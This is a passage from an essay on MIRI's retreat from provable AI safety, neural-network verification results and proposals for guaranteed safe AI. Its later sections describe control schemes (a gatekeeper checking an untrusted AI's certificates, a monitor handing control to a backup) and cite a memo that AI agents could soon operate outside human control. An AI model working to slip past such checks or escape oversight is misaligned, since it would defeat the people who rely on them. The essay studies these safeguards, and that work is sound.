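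In the same update that reported the failure, MIRI named two Agent Foundations projects as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent and its environment are separate things with a fixed channel between them, and let the boundary depend on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Both continue the 2014 agenda's attempt to describe an agent that is part of a world too big for it to model fully.

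In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. The institute's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under the institute's legal umbrella, but decided that "parting ways made the most sense".

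Demski wrote more bluntly that the institute had "eliminated" the team. Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and was out of a job when they ended.

MIRI closed the team in 2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky thought its mathematics would come too late. They did not suggest that the work was wrong or had stopped producing results, and MIRI called some of it "stellar". In 2020, by contrast, they had lost hope in a particular project and were unsure whether its theory was sound.

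Demski continued the research independently. Several people inside and outside the institute had advised Demski to carry on with much the same work, and Demski still considered tiling the priority. Research on tiling might show when an AI would want to preserve its own safety properties, and when people would be justified in trusting an AI they could not predict in detail. The tiling theorems that Demski published with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025 came out of this independent work.

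### A campaign for a halt

Since then the institute has mostly tried to persuade people that nobody should build superintelligent AI yet. In 2025 its main project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its technical governance team, which it began assembling in 2024, compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team also drafted a sample treaty to show that a halt was possible.

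MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its newsletter for June, introduced a daily news service about AI and reported an opinion article calling on the US government to lead a halt. It also mentioned six new papers on technical governance. By early December the latest posts on MIRI's blog were still mostly about policy. One memo argued that AI agents would probably soon be able to operate outside human control, so a government could not simply shut them down. Another collected signs that China was willing to negotiate.

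The institute never stopped technical research entirely. Gretta Duleba managed its communications team before leaving in early 2026 to work on alignment independently. In a comment in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) described technical alignment as a much smaller part of the institute's work than before, but still necessary. The institute does not want AI research to stop forever, so somebody will have to solve the technical problem before research resumes.

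## Whether those reasons match the objections

Of the critics' six objections, only the one about time appears plainly among the institute's reasons for giving up its research. Two others resemble reasons it gave, and the remaining three do not appear at all.

| Objection | Match with the stated reasons | The institute's view of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | No match | Never conceded it |
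| Computational cost | No match | Never conceded it |
| Inherent unpredictability | Related reason | Feared it in neural networks, but not in every possible AGI |
| No precise goal | Related reason | Accepted from the start that a good goal is hard to specify |
| The physical world | No match | Accepted it from the start |
| Time | Same reason | Knew of the risk by 2013 and cited it in 2020 and 2024 |

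### The objection about time

Legg predicted in 2008 that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. MIRI's leaders eventually made much the same comparison. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was scaling back its new research after "less concrete progress than we expected". In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it said it was increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time.

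It had known about this risk for years, since Muehlhauser acknowledged it in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published.

The critics and the institute drew different conclusions from the shortage of time. Legg, Fox and Sotala wanted people to make the first AGI safer, even if imperfectly, while the institute decided that nobody should build AGI yet. The institute's position is closer to Hibbard's, who called for government regulation in 2003, although a worldwide halt goes much further than the regulatory agency he had in mind.

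### The other five objections

Soares came close to the objection about unpredictability in 2018, when he argued that an AGI built by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. Loosemore and Goertzel expected something similar of every highly intelligent system, but Soares thought the problem was gradient descent and looked for another method. After that search failed, he considered a mistaken theory as one of three possible explanations. If that was the cause, Loosemore may have been right as well.

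The institute never denied that a good goal is hard to specify. It cut back its machine-learning agenda, which dealt with this problem directly, in favour of research that looked more tractable, but it did not abandon the whole programme.

The institute had also accepted that no proof could cover everything in the physical world, which is why Yudkowsky confined his claims to events inside a chip. It did not accept that logic made proofs impossible. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents the difficulty with self-trust as an open problem. When the institute reported its cutbacks in December 2020, it also announced a paper by Andrew Critch that extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. The institute did not give computing power as a reason for stopping either, and it never got far enough with a provable design to find out how slowly one would run.

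MIRI's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of its real ones, because running out of time is less embarrassing than having been wrong, and outsiders cannot check its secret research from 2017 to 2020. But the statements don't read like excuses. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares did not rule out that MIRI had been wrong.

This history supports at least three readings: that the critics were right, that events moved faster than the research, and that the critics objected to a promise that nobody had made.

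### "The critics were right"

People who work on an impossible problem usually get partial results that depend on assumptions no real system meets, and after some years they report that progress is too slow, rather than discovering that the problem is impossible. This fairly describes the research on tiling. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the problem in 2013, and twelve years later Demski and colleagues still expected the next round of theorems to be woefully unrealistic. The institute never published a proof of goal preservation for an AI that could do useful work.

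MIRI had also lowered its aims before it stopped the research. By 2018 Soares described the purpose of the research as becoming less confused, a much more modest goal than provably correct rewrites. He and Yudkowsky have since become more pessimistic. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update (MIRI, 2024), both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people that produces. This comes close to admitting that the task is infeasible for anyone now alive.

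This still differs from what most of the critics argued. They thought the obstacles lay in logic, computing power, the nature of intelligence or the vagueness of human values, all of which a cleverer mathematician would also face. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to think a cleverer mathematician might succeed. The retreat therefore supports Legg's forecast about time but doesn't show that the other five objections were correct.

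### "The work was overtaken"

Failing to solve a problem in time does not show that it has no solution. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, summarized Soares and Yudkowsky's position as he understood it in a 2022 forum discussion. He said the research had produced results, but too slowly for them to believe it would matter to humanity's survival. Soares and Yudkowsky had not checked his summary, but it agrees with the reasons the institute gave in 2020 and 2024.

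The institute's researchers also came to expect AGI sooner, so a programme that had once looked reasonably fast could look hopeless even if it had hit no new obstacles.

Very few people had tried, either. A commenter on the 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades searching for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, because they all assumed that something must be absolutely at rest. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter was discussing alignment in general, but the comparison applies at least as well to safety proofs, which fewer people studied.

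This seems to me the reading that best fits the institute's own statements, but "too slow" covers a lot of ground.

The work would have been too slow for the institute whether it needed ten more years or five hundred. If proofs are five hundred years away, anyone deciding what to do about AI now can treat them as infeasible.

### "The institute never promised it"

In his clearest statements from 2005 to 2010, Yudkowsky limited the promise to what happens inside the machine. In one essay he described a theorem that, if the transistors in a chip behave as they should, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". He added that cosmic rays could still strike the chip and overwrite the whole program with an evil AI. Goertzel's hungry aliens and future revolutions in physics are outside the scope of such a theorem, so they are not objections to it.

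But the same essay also requires a precise definition of "try to be Friendly". The definition would have to cover how the AI learns about the world, recognises what matters in it, and chooses between actions. The objection that nobody can write down a precise goal therefore applies to the promise Yudkowsky actually made.

Besides worrying about physics and vague goals, Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove something close to the goal-preservation theorem for a practical design, so he had not simply misunderstood the promise. He raised this doubt in the 2010 post that IEET also published. Loosemore's argument was also about the system itself, and Legg's point about time applies to any ambitious theorem. This reading therefore answers the objection about the physical world but not most of the others.

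The institute's wording also contributed to the confusion. In the October 2013 post, MIRI said that "provably Friendly" was not a guarantee, but still insisted that an AI without a proof "definitely won't work". About a year later, someone from the institute wrote in a forum discussion that it wanted a sufficient guarantee of stable, friendly behaviour but never expected a definite proof. According to this person, the researchers used logic mainly because it let them build simple models of problems that were otherwise hard to study. One reader wrote that it is natural to doubt people's judgment when they change their reasons after criticism and conclude that they should carry on with exactly the same research.

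The suspicion is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky had given both reasons in June 2013. But the institute's position on whether proof was necessary seems to have softened. In 2017 Soares wrote that he did not expect an AGI's code to need to be "literally proven-safe in order to be worth running". This is hard to reconcile with "definitely won't work", unless the earlier statement referred only to proofs about a few critical parts. Either way, the institute had stopped publicly insisting on proof several years before it gave up the research.

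### How much the retreat can show

The institute's retreat is weak evidence that proofs are infeasible, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the institute had a 95% chance of quitting by 2020 if proofs are infeasible, and an 80% chance if they are feasible but slow, because a small group with a short deadline would probably have quit anyway. The retreat then multiplies the odds that proofs are infeasible by 95/80, or about 1.2. Someone who began at 50% would move to 54%, and someone who began at 20% would move to 23%.

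The retreat is much better evidence against the more hopeful view that proofs are feasible and would come quickly. If the institute had only a 10% chance of quitting in that case, its retreat multiplies the odds of "infeasible" over "feasible and quick" by 9.5. The critics were therefore justified in doubting the institute's plan, even if they were wrong about the mathematics.

Even a factor of 1.2 may be too generous, because the research closest to safety proofs continued at the institute until 2024.

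Several independent failures would be stronger evidence. If ten teams had tried and quit, each with the same 95% and 80% chances, the odds would shift by a factor of about 5.6. But this calculation assumes that the teams failed independently, and people who share assumptions are likely to fail together. A detailed account of what went wrong between 2017 and 2020 might also be more informative than the failure alone, since it could show whether the project was badly run or the theory was mistaken.

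A proof of goal preservation for a modest but useful program that learns and rewrites itself would be even more informative. Suppose the chance of such a proof within ten years is 2% if proofs for serious systems are infeasible, but 20% if they are feasible but slow. Finding one in that time would then cut the odds of infeasibility to a tenth of what they were, while not finding one would multiply them by only about 1.2. The result most damaging to the case for feasibility would be a theorem that rules out goal preservation for the kinds of design engineers might choose, rather than for all possible programs.

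### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his view of what the institute called "highly reliable agent design" in 2017. This was the part of the 2014 agenda that included tiling and logical uncertainty. His view is better evidence than the institute's later retreat, because he examined the research itself.

Dewey thought there was roughly a 25% chance that the research would apply to advanced AI. He gave a mature version about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, assuming that researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

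Dewey's main reason was a lack of precedents. The institute wanted complete descriptions of good reasoning, derived from axioms, and he could not find a case where anyone had used such a description to design an AI system or fix a problem in one. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which did not seem to have helped with either task, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them. He also thought it plausible that a practical system could only approximate the theory, and that the approximation would lose most of the properties that made the theory attractive. He said he had not gathered evidence on this point. Fox and Sotala had made much the same argument in 2013.

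He also gave some weight to other people's opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the institute's papers. Some found parts of the work novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other technical research.

Soares replied that the theory was meant to help people avoid small early mistakes that become very hard to correct. He compared these to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. A theory could help prevent such mistakes without ever producing a safety proof, so Dewey's 25% is not an estimate of whether proofs are feasible. It is more directly relevant to whether they would have been useful. Engineers might have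 learned little about the systems they were building even from a valid theorem about idealised agents.

Dewey's estimate would probably be lower now. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017, and the leading systems are still neural networks. He nevertheless supported funding some of the research, because few other people would do it and a 10% chance of significant help was worth having.

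### Whether the institute should have tried at all

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that the institute's plan of about 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai thought there were good enough reasons to reject the plan at the time, though a defender might say that nobody could have known how hard the problem was without trying.

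Two of these reasons would apply even to an AI with a safety proof. The plan depended on new and controversial philosophy about what is good, and a small team had little chance of finding every hidden problem in its design. Dai concluded that the plan was pointless if the team was cautious enough never to switch the AI on, and reckless otherwise. In the discussion that followed, Dai pointed to the failures of "provably secure" cryptography, whose proofs anyone could check. A small team working quickly and in secret would be much less likely to find its own mistakes. Dai had already argued in a 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have completely correct answers to so many philosophical problems.

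Dai's other reasons were political. The plan would have given a small group enormous power, most people would not have trusted that group if they had known about it, and the plan encouraged others to join the race. For the last point, Dai cited Legg, who first heard about AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Legg, who had warned the institute that others would build AGI first, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and it became one of the institute's strongest rivals.

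Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the institute in a comment he described as 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. He thought publicising AI may well have sped up the race, but the plan to build a Friendly AI probably hadn't. DeepMind's founders had taken a very different technical approach and probably did not expect the institute to succeed. Byrnes also argued that any project to build superintelligence, including one run by governments, would face Dai's other problems. As he understood it, the case for the plan was that it was very bad but better than the alternatives, so listing the plan's faults could not refute that case.

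Other commenters doubted that the institute had ever seriously intended to build such an AI itself. Dai had written that the AI was meant to "take over the world", and toned this down after they objected. But Yudkowsky had summarised the institute's founding logic as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us" in a video posted by 2011.

Dai preferred to delay AI and increase human intelligence first, so that more capable people could work on the problem. Byrnes was sceptical, because today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe. The institute's leaders have ended up close to Dai's position, since they now campaign for a halt and favour human enhancement. Yudkowsky was already open to enhancement in 2008, when he wrote that he was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that he might switch jobs if somebody found a better way to enhance people.

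## Whether theorems about large neural networks are within reach

The critics made their forecasts before anyone knew how the most capable AI systems would work. Those systems turned out to be neural networks trained by gradient descent, so researchers can now test two objections on real examples. One was that proofs would require too much computing power, and the other was that intelligent systems would be too unpredictable to prove things about. Researchers have proved theorems about an image network with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But those theorems cover only small changes to single pictures, and the results for whole language models are much weaker.

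### What a theorem about a network looks like

A trained network is a fixed formula that turns one list of numbers into another. A typical theorem is that the output stays within some bound for every input in some set. The most widely studied case is local robustness. For a picture that a network correctly labels as a cat, the theorem is that the network still labels it as a cat no matter how the brightness of each pixel changes, up to one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

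A verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, has to examine the network's internals because there are too many inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts that are 20 items long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to query it on every possible text up to the chosen length.

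The usual method is bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network takes one number x between −2 and 2. It has two neurons, a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x), and its output is a − 2b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here a lies between 0 and 3, and b between 0 and 2. The output would be largest if a were 3 and b were 0, so the bound is 3, which is too high to help. Those two values cannot occur together, because a is 3 only when x is 2, and b is then also 2.

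A better version takes into account that both neurons depend on x. Over this range, a is at most 0.75x + 1.5 and b is at least 0.375x, so a − 2b is at most 0.75x + 1.5 − 0.75x, which is 1.5. This bound is much closer, but still not tight enough.

The verifier then splits the problem in two, a step called branching. If x is below 0, b is 0 and a is less than 1, so the output is less than 1. If x is 0 or more, a is x + 1 and b is x, so the output is 1 − x, which is at most 1. The output never exceeds 1 in either case, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound keeps splitting any case that the bounds cannot settle.

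Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons of this type could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve a huge family of notoriously hard problems.

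Bounds also get looser with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the simplest bounds for part of the calculation, the results were off by up to 6 for a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by almost 800 with six layers. Memory is another limit. Checking a network with one very wide layer, whose parameters took up 4 gigabytes, needed about 27 gigabytes on a single graphics processor. Splitting the work between two processors halved this, but more hardware does not remove the exponential growth in cases.

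### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verifiers do much better in practice than the worst case suggests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 of them. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

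| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is suitable for a given range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Electricity grid planning | 680,000 | Plans stay close to physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
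| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label survives pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 1.8 million | Label survives pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of neurons being on or off. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. The verifier α,β-CROWN later settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a real network.

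Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of VGG-16 and only 62% of the vision transformer properties. Some of the VGG-16 properties let just one pixel change, which makes them much easier to prove. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are hard to bound tightly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and this test would rarely reveal a wrongly reported proof because its designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

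Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Verifiers are ordinary programs with bugs, and many are designed for exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier, but it seems to make the network less capable. One set of problems used classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps labelled 84% of test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. Goertzel predicted this sort of trade-off in 2010. Better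 training methods might reduce it.

### Theorems about language models

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Researchers who try to verify language models therefore still work mainly with much smaller ones, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the first verification of this model from input to output. They allow small changes to the list of numbers that represents each word. The changes they usually study are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest real word, so a theorem about them would not cover replacing even one word with a synonym.

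It is also doubtful whether the result for the whole model is a proof. Zhang and colleagues approximate the model with a linear formula, estimate the error as the largest found in samples, and double that estimate for safety. They call their results sound, and a search for counterexamples found none, but the true error could exceed the doubled estimate. They also have a formula for a guaranteed limit on the error, but in a small test model that limit was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

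Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work on GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Researchers often explain a layer using a simpler stand-in whose parts have readable labels, such as "workplace culture". Ladner and Althoff calculate a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when someone rewords the text. The difference grows in later layers. Retraining one stand-in reduced the limit by about 90%, but they still could not prove that more than two or three of its 20 most active labels would stay in the top 20.

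Some of these proofs fail because the statement to be proved is false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. α,β-CROWN proved nothing about the traffic sign readers, but it found pictures that fooled them in 36 of 45 problems. This instability partly supports the critics who expected intelligent systems to be unpredictable.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

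Branch-and-bound needs no knowledge of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's algorithm from its parameters.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer and 8,320 parameters. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so the paper tries them all and compares the result with shorter proofs. Each bound applies to accuracy over all inputs, which is a much broader claim than robustness around one input.

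When they examined a network, they found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The largest number therefore dominates, and the network copies it to the output. This suggested several proofs. They showed, for example, that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that combine them. They tried 102 ways of building a proof on 151 networks, with these average results for three of them:

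| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the patterns in the network's parameters | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network made the proof millions of times shorter, but the guarantee was weaker. Among proofs of similar length, those based on an explanation that matched the network more closely usually gave stronger guarantees. Without one of the mathematical tricks that Gross and colleagues took from their explanation, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

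Gross and colleagues called the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the network's choice of which number to attend to, and it is about 600 times as strong as the next. The remaining patterns look like noise and barely affect the network's answers, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

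*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging explanations of networks, because a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. They used a more detailed explanation to get a tighter bound without making the proof longer.

In all this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for automating this. The recipe starts with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network using a single list of features, and turns that description into a proof. But for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the recipe gave useful bounds only within single layers. The bound for the whole model was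 vacuous, meaning that it ruled nothing out.

The bound on the error after each layer is the bound from the layer before, multiplied by the most that the new layer could amplify it, plus any error the new layer adds. If every layer could double the earlier error and add 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 10. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but nobody can use this in a proof without explaining why it happens.

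### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, funded the study by Gross and colleagues. The center has also looked for a less demanding alternative to proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 10,000, and a proof must allow for this unless it can rule it out. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be around 100. A heuristic argument starts with an estimate of 100, which is revised if new information turns up. If someone shows that 2,000 of the errors always have the same sign as each other, the estimate rises to about 2,000.

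Heuristic arguments are close to how mathematicians reason about questions they cannot yet settle, and they deal directly with the leftover noise in a network. Gross and colleagues suggested moving from worst-case guarantees to heuristic ones for this reason. Zhang and colleagues' sampled error estimate is a similar compromise, but it comes from measurement rather than from an argument about how the network works.

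The difficulty is finding a general rule for updating the estimates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that such a rule should have, but knew of none that had them all. They particularly wanted a rule that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Yudkowsky had raised a related problem about uncertain agents in 2013, noting that true but one-sided evidence could get a harmful change approved. A heuristic argument may be enough when nobody is trying to mislead the person who checks it, but it would be much less reassuring if it came from an AI that people did not trust.

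### Whether a short proof exists to be found

When Goertzel published his objections in 2010, long formal proofs took experts years of work. AI systems can now do much of that work. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson discussed the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI had just released. This problem about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s, and a computer can check versions of both proofs. Yudkowsky's 2005 plan needed an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician, and this no longer looks like the main difficulty.

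AI has also reduced the work of writing verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University built a verifier called vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track to the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers. But it did poorly on many of the same problems, proving only 111 of the 200 vision transformer properties. Many of its methods came from existing verifiers, so we can't infer from its result whether an AI could invent much better ones.

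Some true statements about large neural networks may have no short proof, in which case more labour would not find one. For example, if a network has memorised a million random answers, a proof that it gets them all right can hardly do better than check them one by one, because the answers have no pattern to use. Complexity theory supports this. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so the widely believed conjecture NP ≠ coNP implies that some networks have true properties with no reasonably short proof. VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, is a simple statement about a highly structured problem.

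Large language models handle texts they have never seen, so they must have more structure than a list of random answers. It is unclear how much of that structure is simple enough to use in a proof. Ladner and Althoff state the standard view that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. Two findings challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

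These findings make short proofs more plausible, because a proof could refer directly to a neuron's job instead of an approximate stand-in, but they fall well short of showing that such proofs exist. A neuron with one main job may also have minor ones, and a proof would have to bound the effects of those and of the remaining 10% of neurons. In the model that writes children's stories, the strongest crosscoder feature at each neuron accounted for only 30% of the total on average. This may be consistent with Anthropic's finding, because the other features might be related to the strongest one, but a proof would still have to deal with them.

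Gross and colleagues understood almost completely the algorithm their networks used to pick the largest of four numbers. Even so, the tightest of their shorter proofs guaranteed, on average, about 5 percentage points less than the true accuracy, and the shortest ones fell short by about 30 points or more. So readable neurons are probably necessary for short proofs about large networks, but they are unlikely to be enough without some way to control the leftover noise.

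For now, the objection that proofs take too much work holds for large language models. It is less clear that Loosemore was right about unpredictability. Gross and colleagues derived a network's overall behaviour from its parts, which he expected to be impossible for intelligent systems, but their network was far too simple to test his claim. Proving a useful bound for a whole language model that writes coherent text would be good evidence against both objections. If verifiers and explanations kept improving but the bounds for whole models stayed vacuous, Loosemore's view would look more likely.

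### Proofs about code that an AI writes

People can prove things about a program written by an AI even if they can't prove anything about the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed making AGI safe this way in *Provably safe systems*. People would decide, with help from AI, what a program must do, and the AI would write both the program and a proof that it meets the requirement. A simple checker would then examine the proof. One existing checker is 300 lines long. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because it cannot make a false statement pass a correct checker.

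Letting the AI choose a design that makes the proof easy avoids most of the problems with neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks", which they thought too messy to verify. People had already built seL4, a verified core for an operating system, but it took enormous effort. AI has since made it much easier to prove that code meets a requirement, so the case for this approach is considerably stronger than it was in 2023. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used AI tools to put the proofs in their paper into a form that a computer could check.

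But Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to replace the networks. They acknowledged that translation programs and chatbots based on neural networks outperform any ordinary code people know how to write. They hoped that AI tools would extract what these networhave learned and turn it into programs whose properties could be proved. This is easy for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, since an engineer can replace it with one line of code, but no one has done it for a large language model.

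A more modest use of formal proof is to put verified code around a network. In 2013 Muehlhauser described a similar design, an agent in which only the top layer of control would allow formal proof. Verified code could, for example, block any command that would take a drone outside its permitted airspace, and the proof would hold however large or strange the network was. It would not cover the network's choices within that airspace.

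## Whether safety in the world can be stated as a theorem

Making proofs easier to produce would not resolve two of the critics' objections. One was that nobody can write down a precise goal for an AGI, and the other was that a proof about the physical world depends on assumptions that may be false. The institute avoided much of the second objection by limiting its theorems to events inside a chip. In the 2020s, other researchers tried to address both problems by proving limits on the harm an AI can do in the world.

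### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this approach. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world-model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world-model is right. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

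A gatekeeper uses these parts on an AI that nobody trusts. Suppose an AI that helps run an electricity grid proposes switching off a power line for repairs.

1. The AI submits its plan with a certificate, such as a proof that the plan keeps the chance of a blackout below an agreed limit.
2. A simple program checks the certificate against the world-model and the specification.
3. If the certificate is valid, the gatekeeper lets the plan through. Otherwise it blocks the plan, and a simpler backup system keeps the grid running.
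4. While the plan is under way, a monitor compares sensor readings with the world-model and hands control to the backup if they disagree.

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require anyone to know how the AI works or what its goals are. This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's promise of a proof about the AI's goals but not about its effects on the world. In terms of the thermostat example, guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to prove a small piece of the outcome theorem in one chosen domain, without the goal-preservation and structure theorems.

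Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These are a few of the levels:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
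| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want in every situation |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the chance of failure | A proven limit with a proof short enough for people to read |

The specification only has to rule out unacceptable effects, which is much easier than defining what is good for people. The AI must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more of something.

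Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifications get harder to write as an AI's work becomes more general. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world-model would need to cover almost anything a user might do with the advice. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this, but would require a way to find out what it believes. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy it, because the AI may find plans that score well and still hurt people.

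### Uncertainty in the world-model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model of the world to be incomplete or inexact. Where they cannot predict something, such as what a person will do, they include a set of possibilities and require the proof to hold for all of them.

In the thermostat example, the earlier proof failed when someone opened a window and doubled the rate k at which heat leaks out. A more cautious model would allow k to take any value from 0.1 to 0.2 at any moment. The guarantee then holds with the window open, but only for outdoor temperatures from 4 to 21 degrees, instead of −11 to 21. If someone also opens the front door, k may rise above 0.2, where the proof no longer applies.

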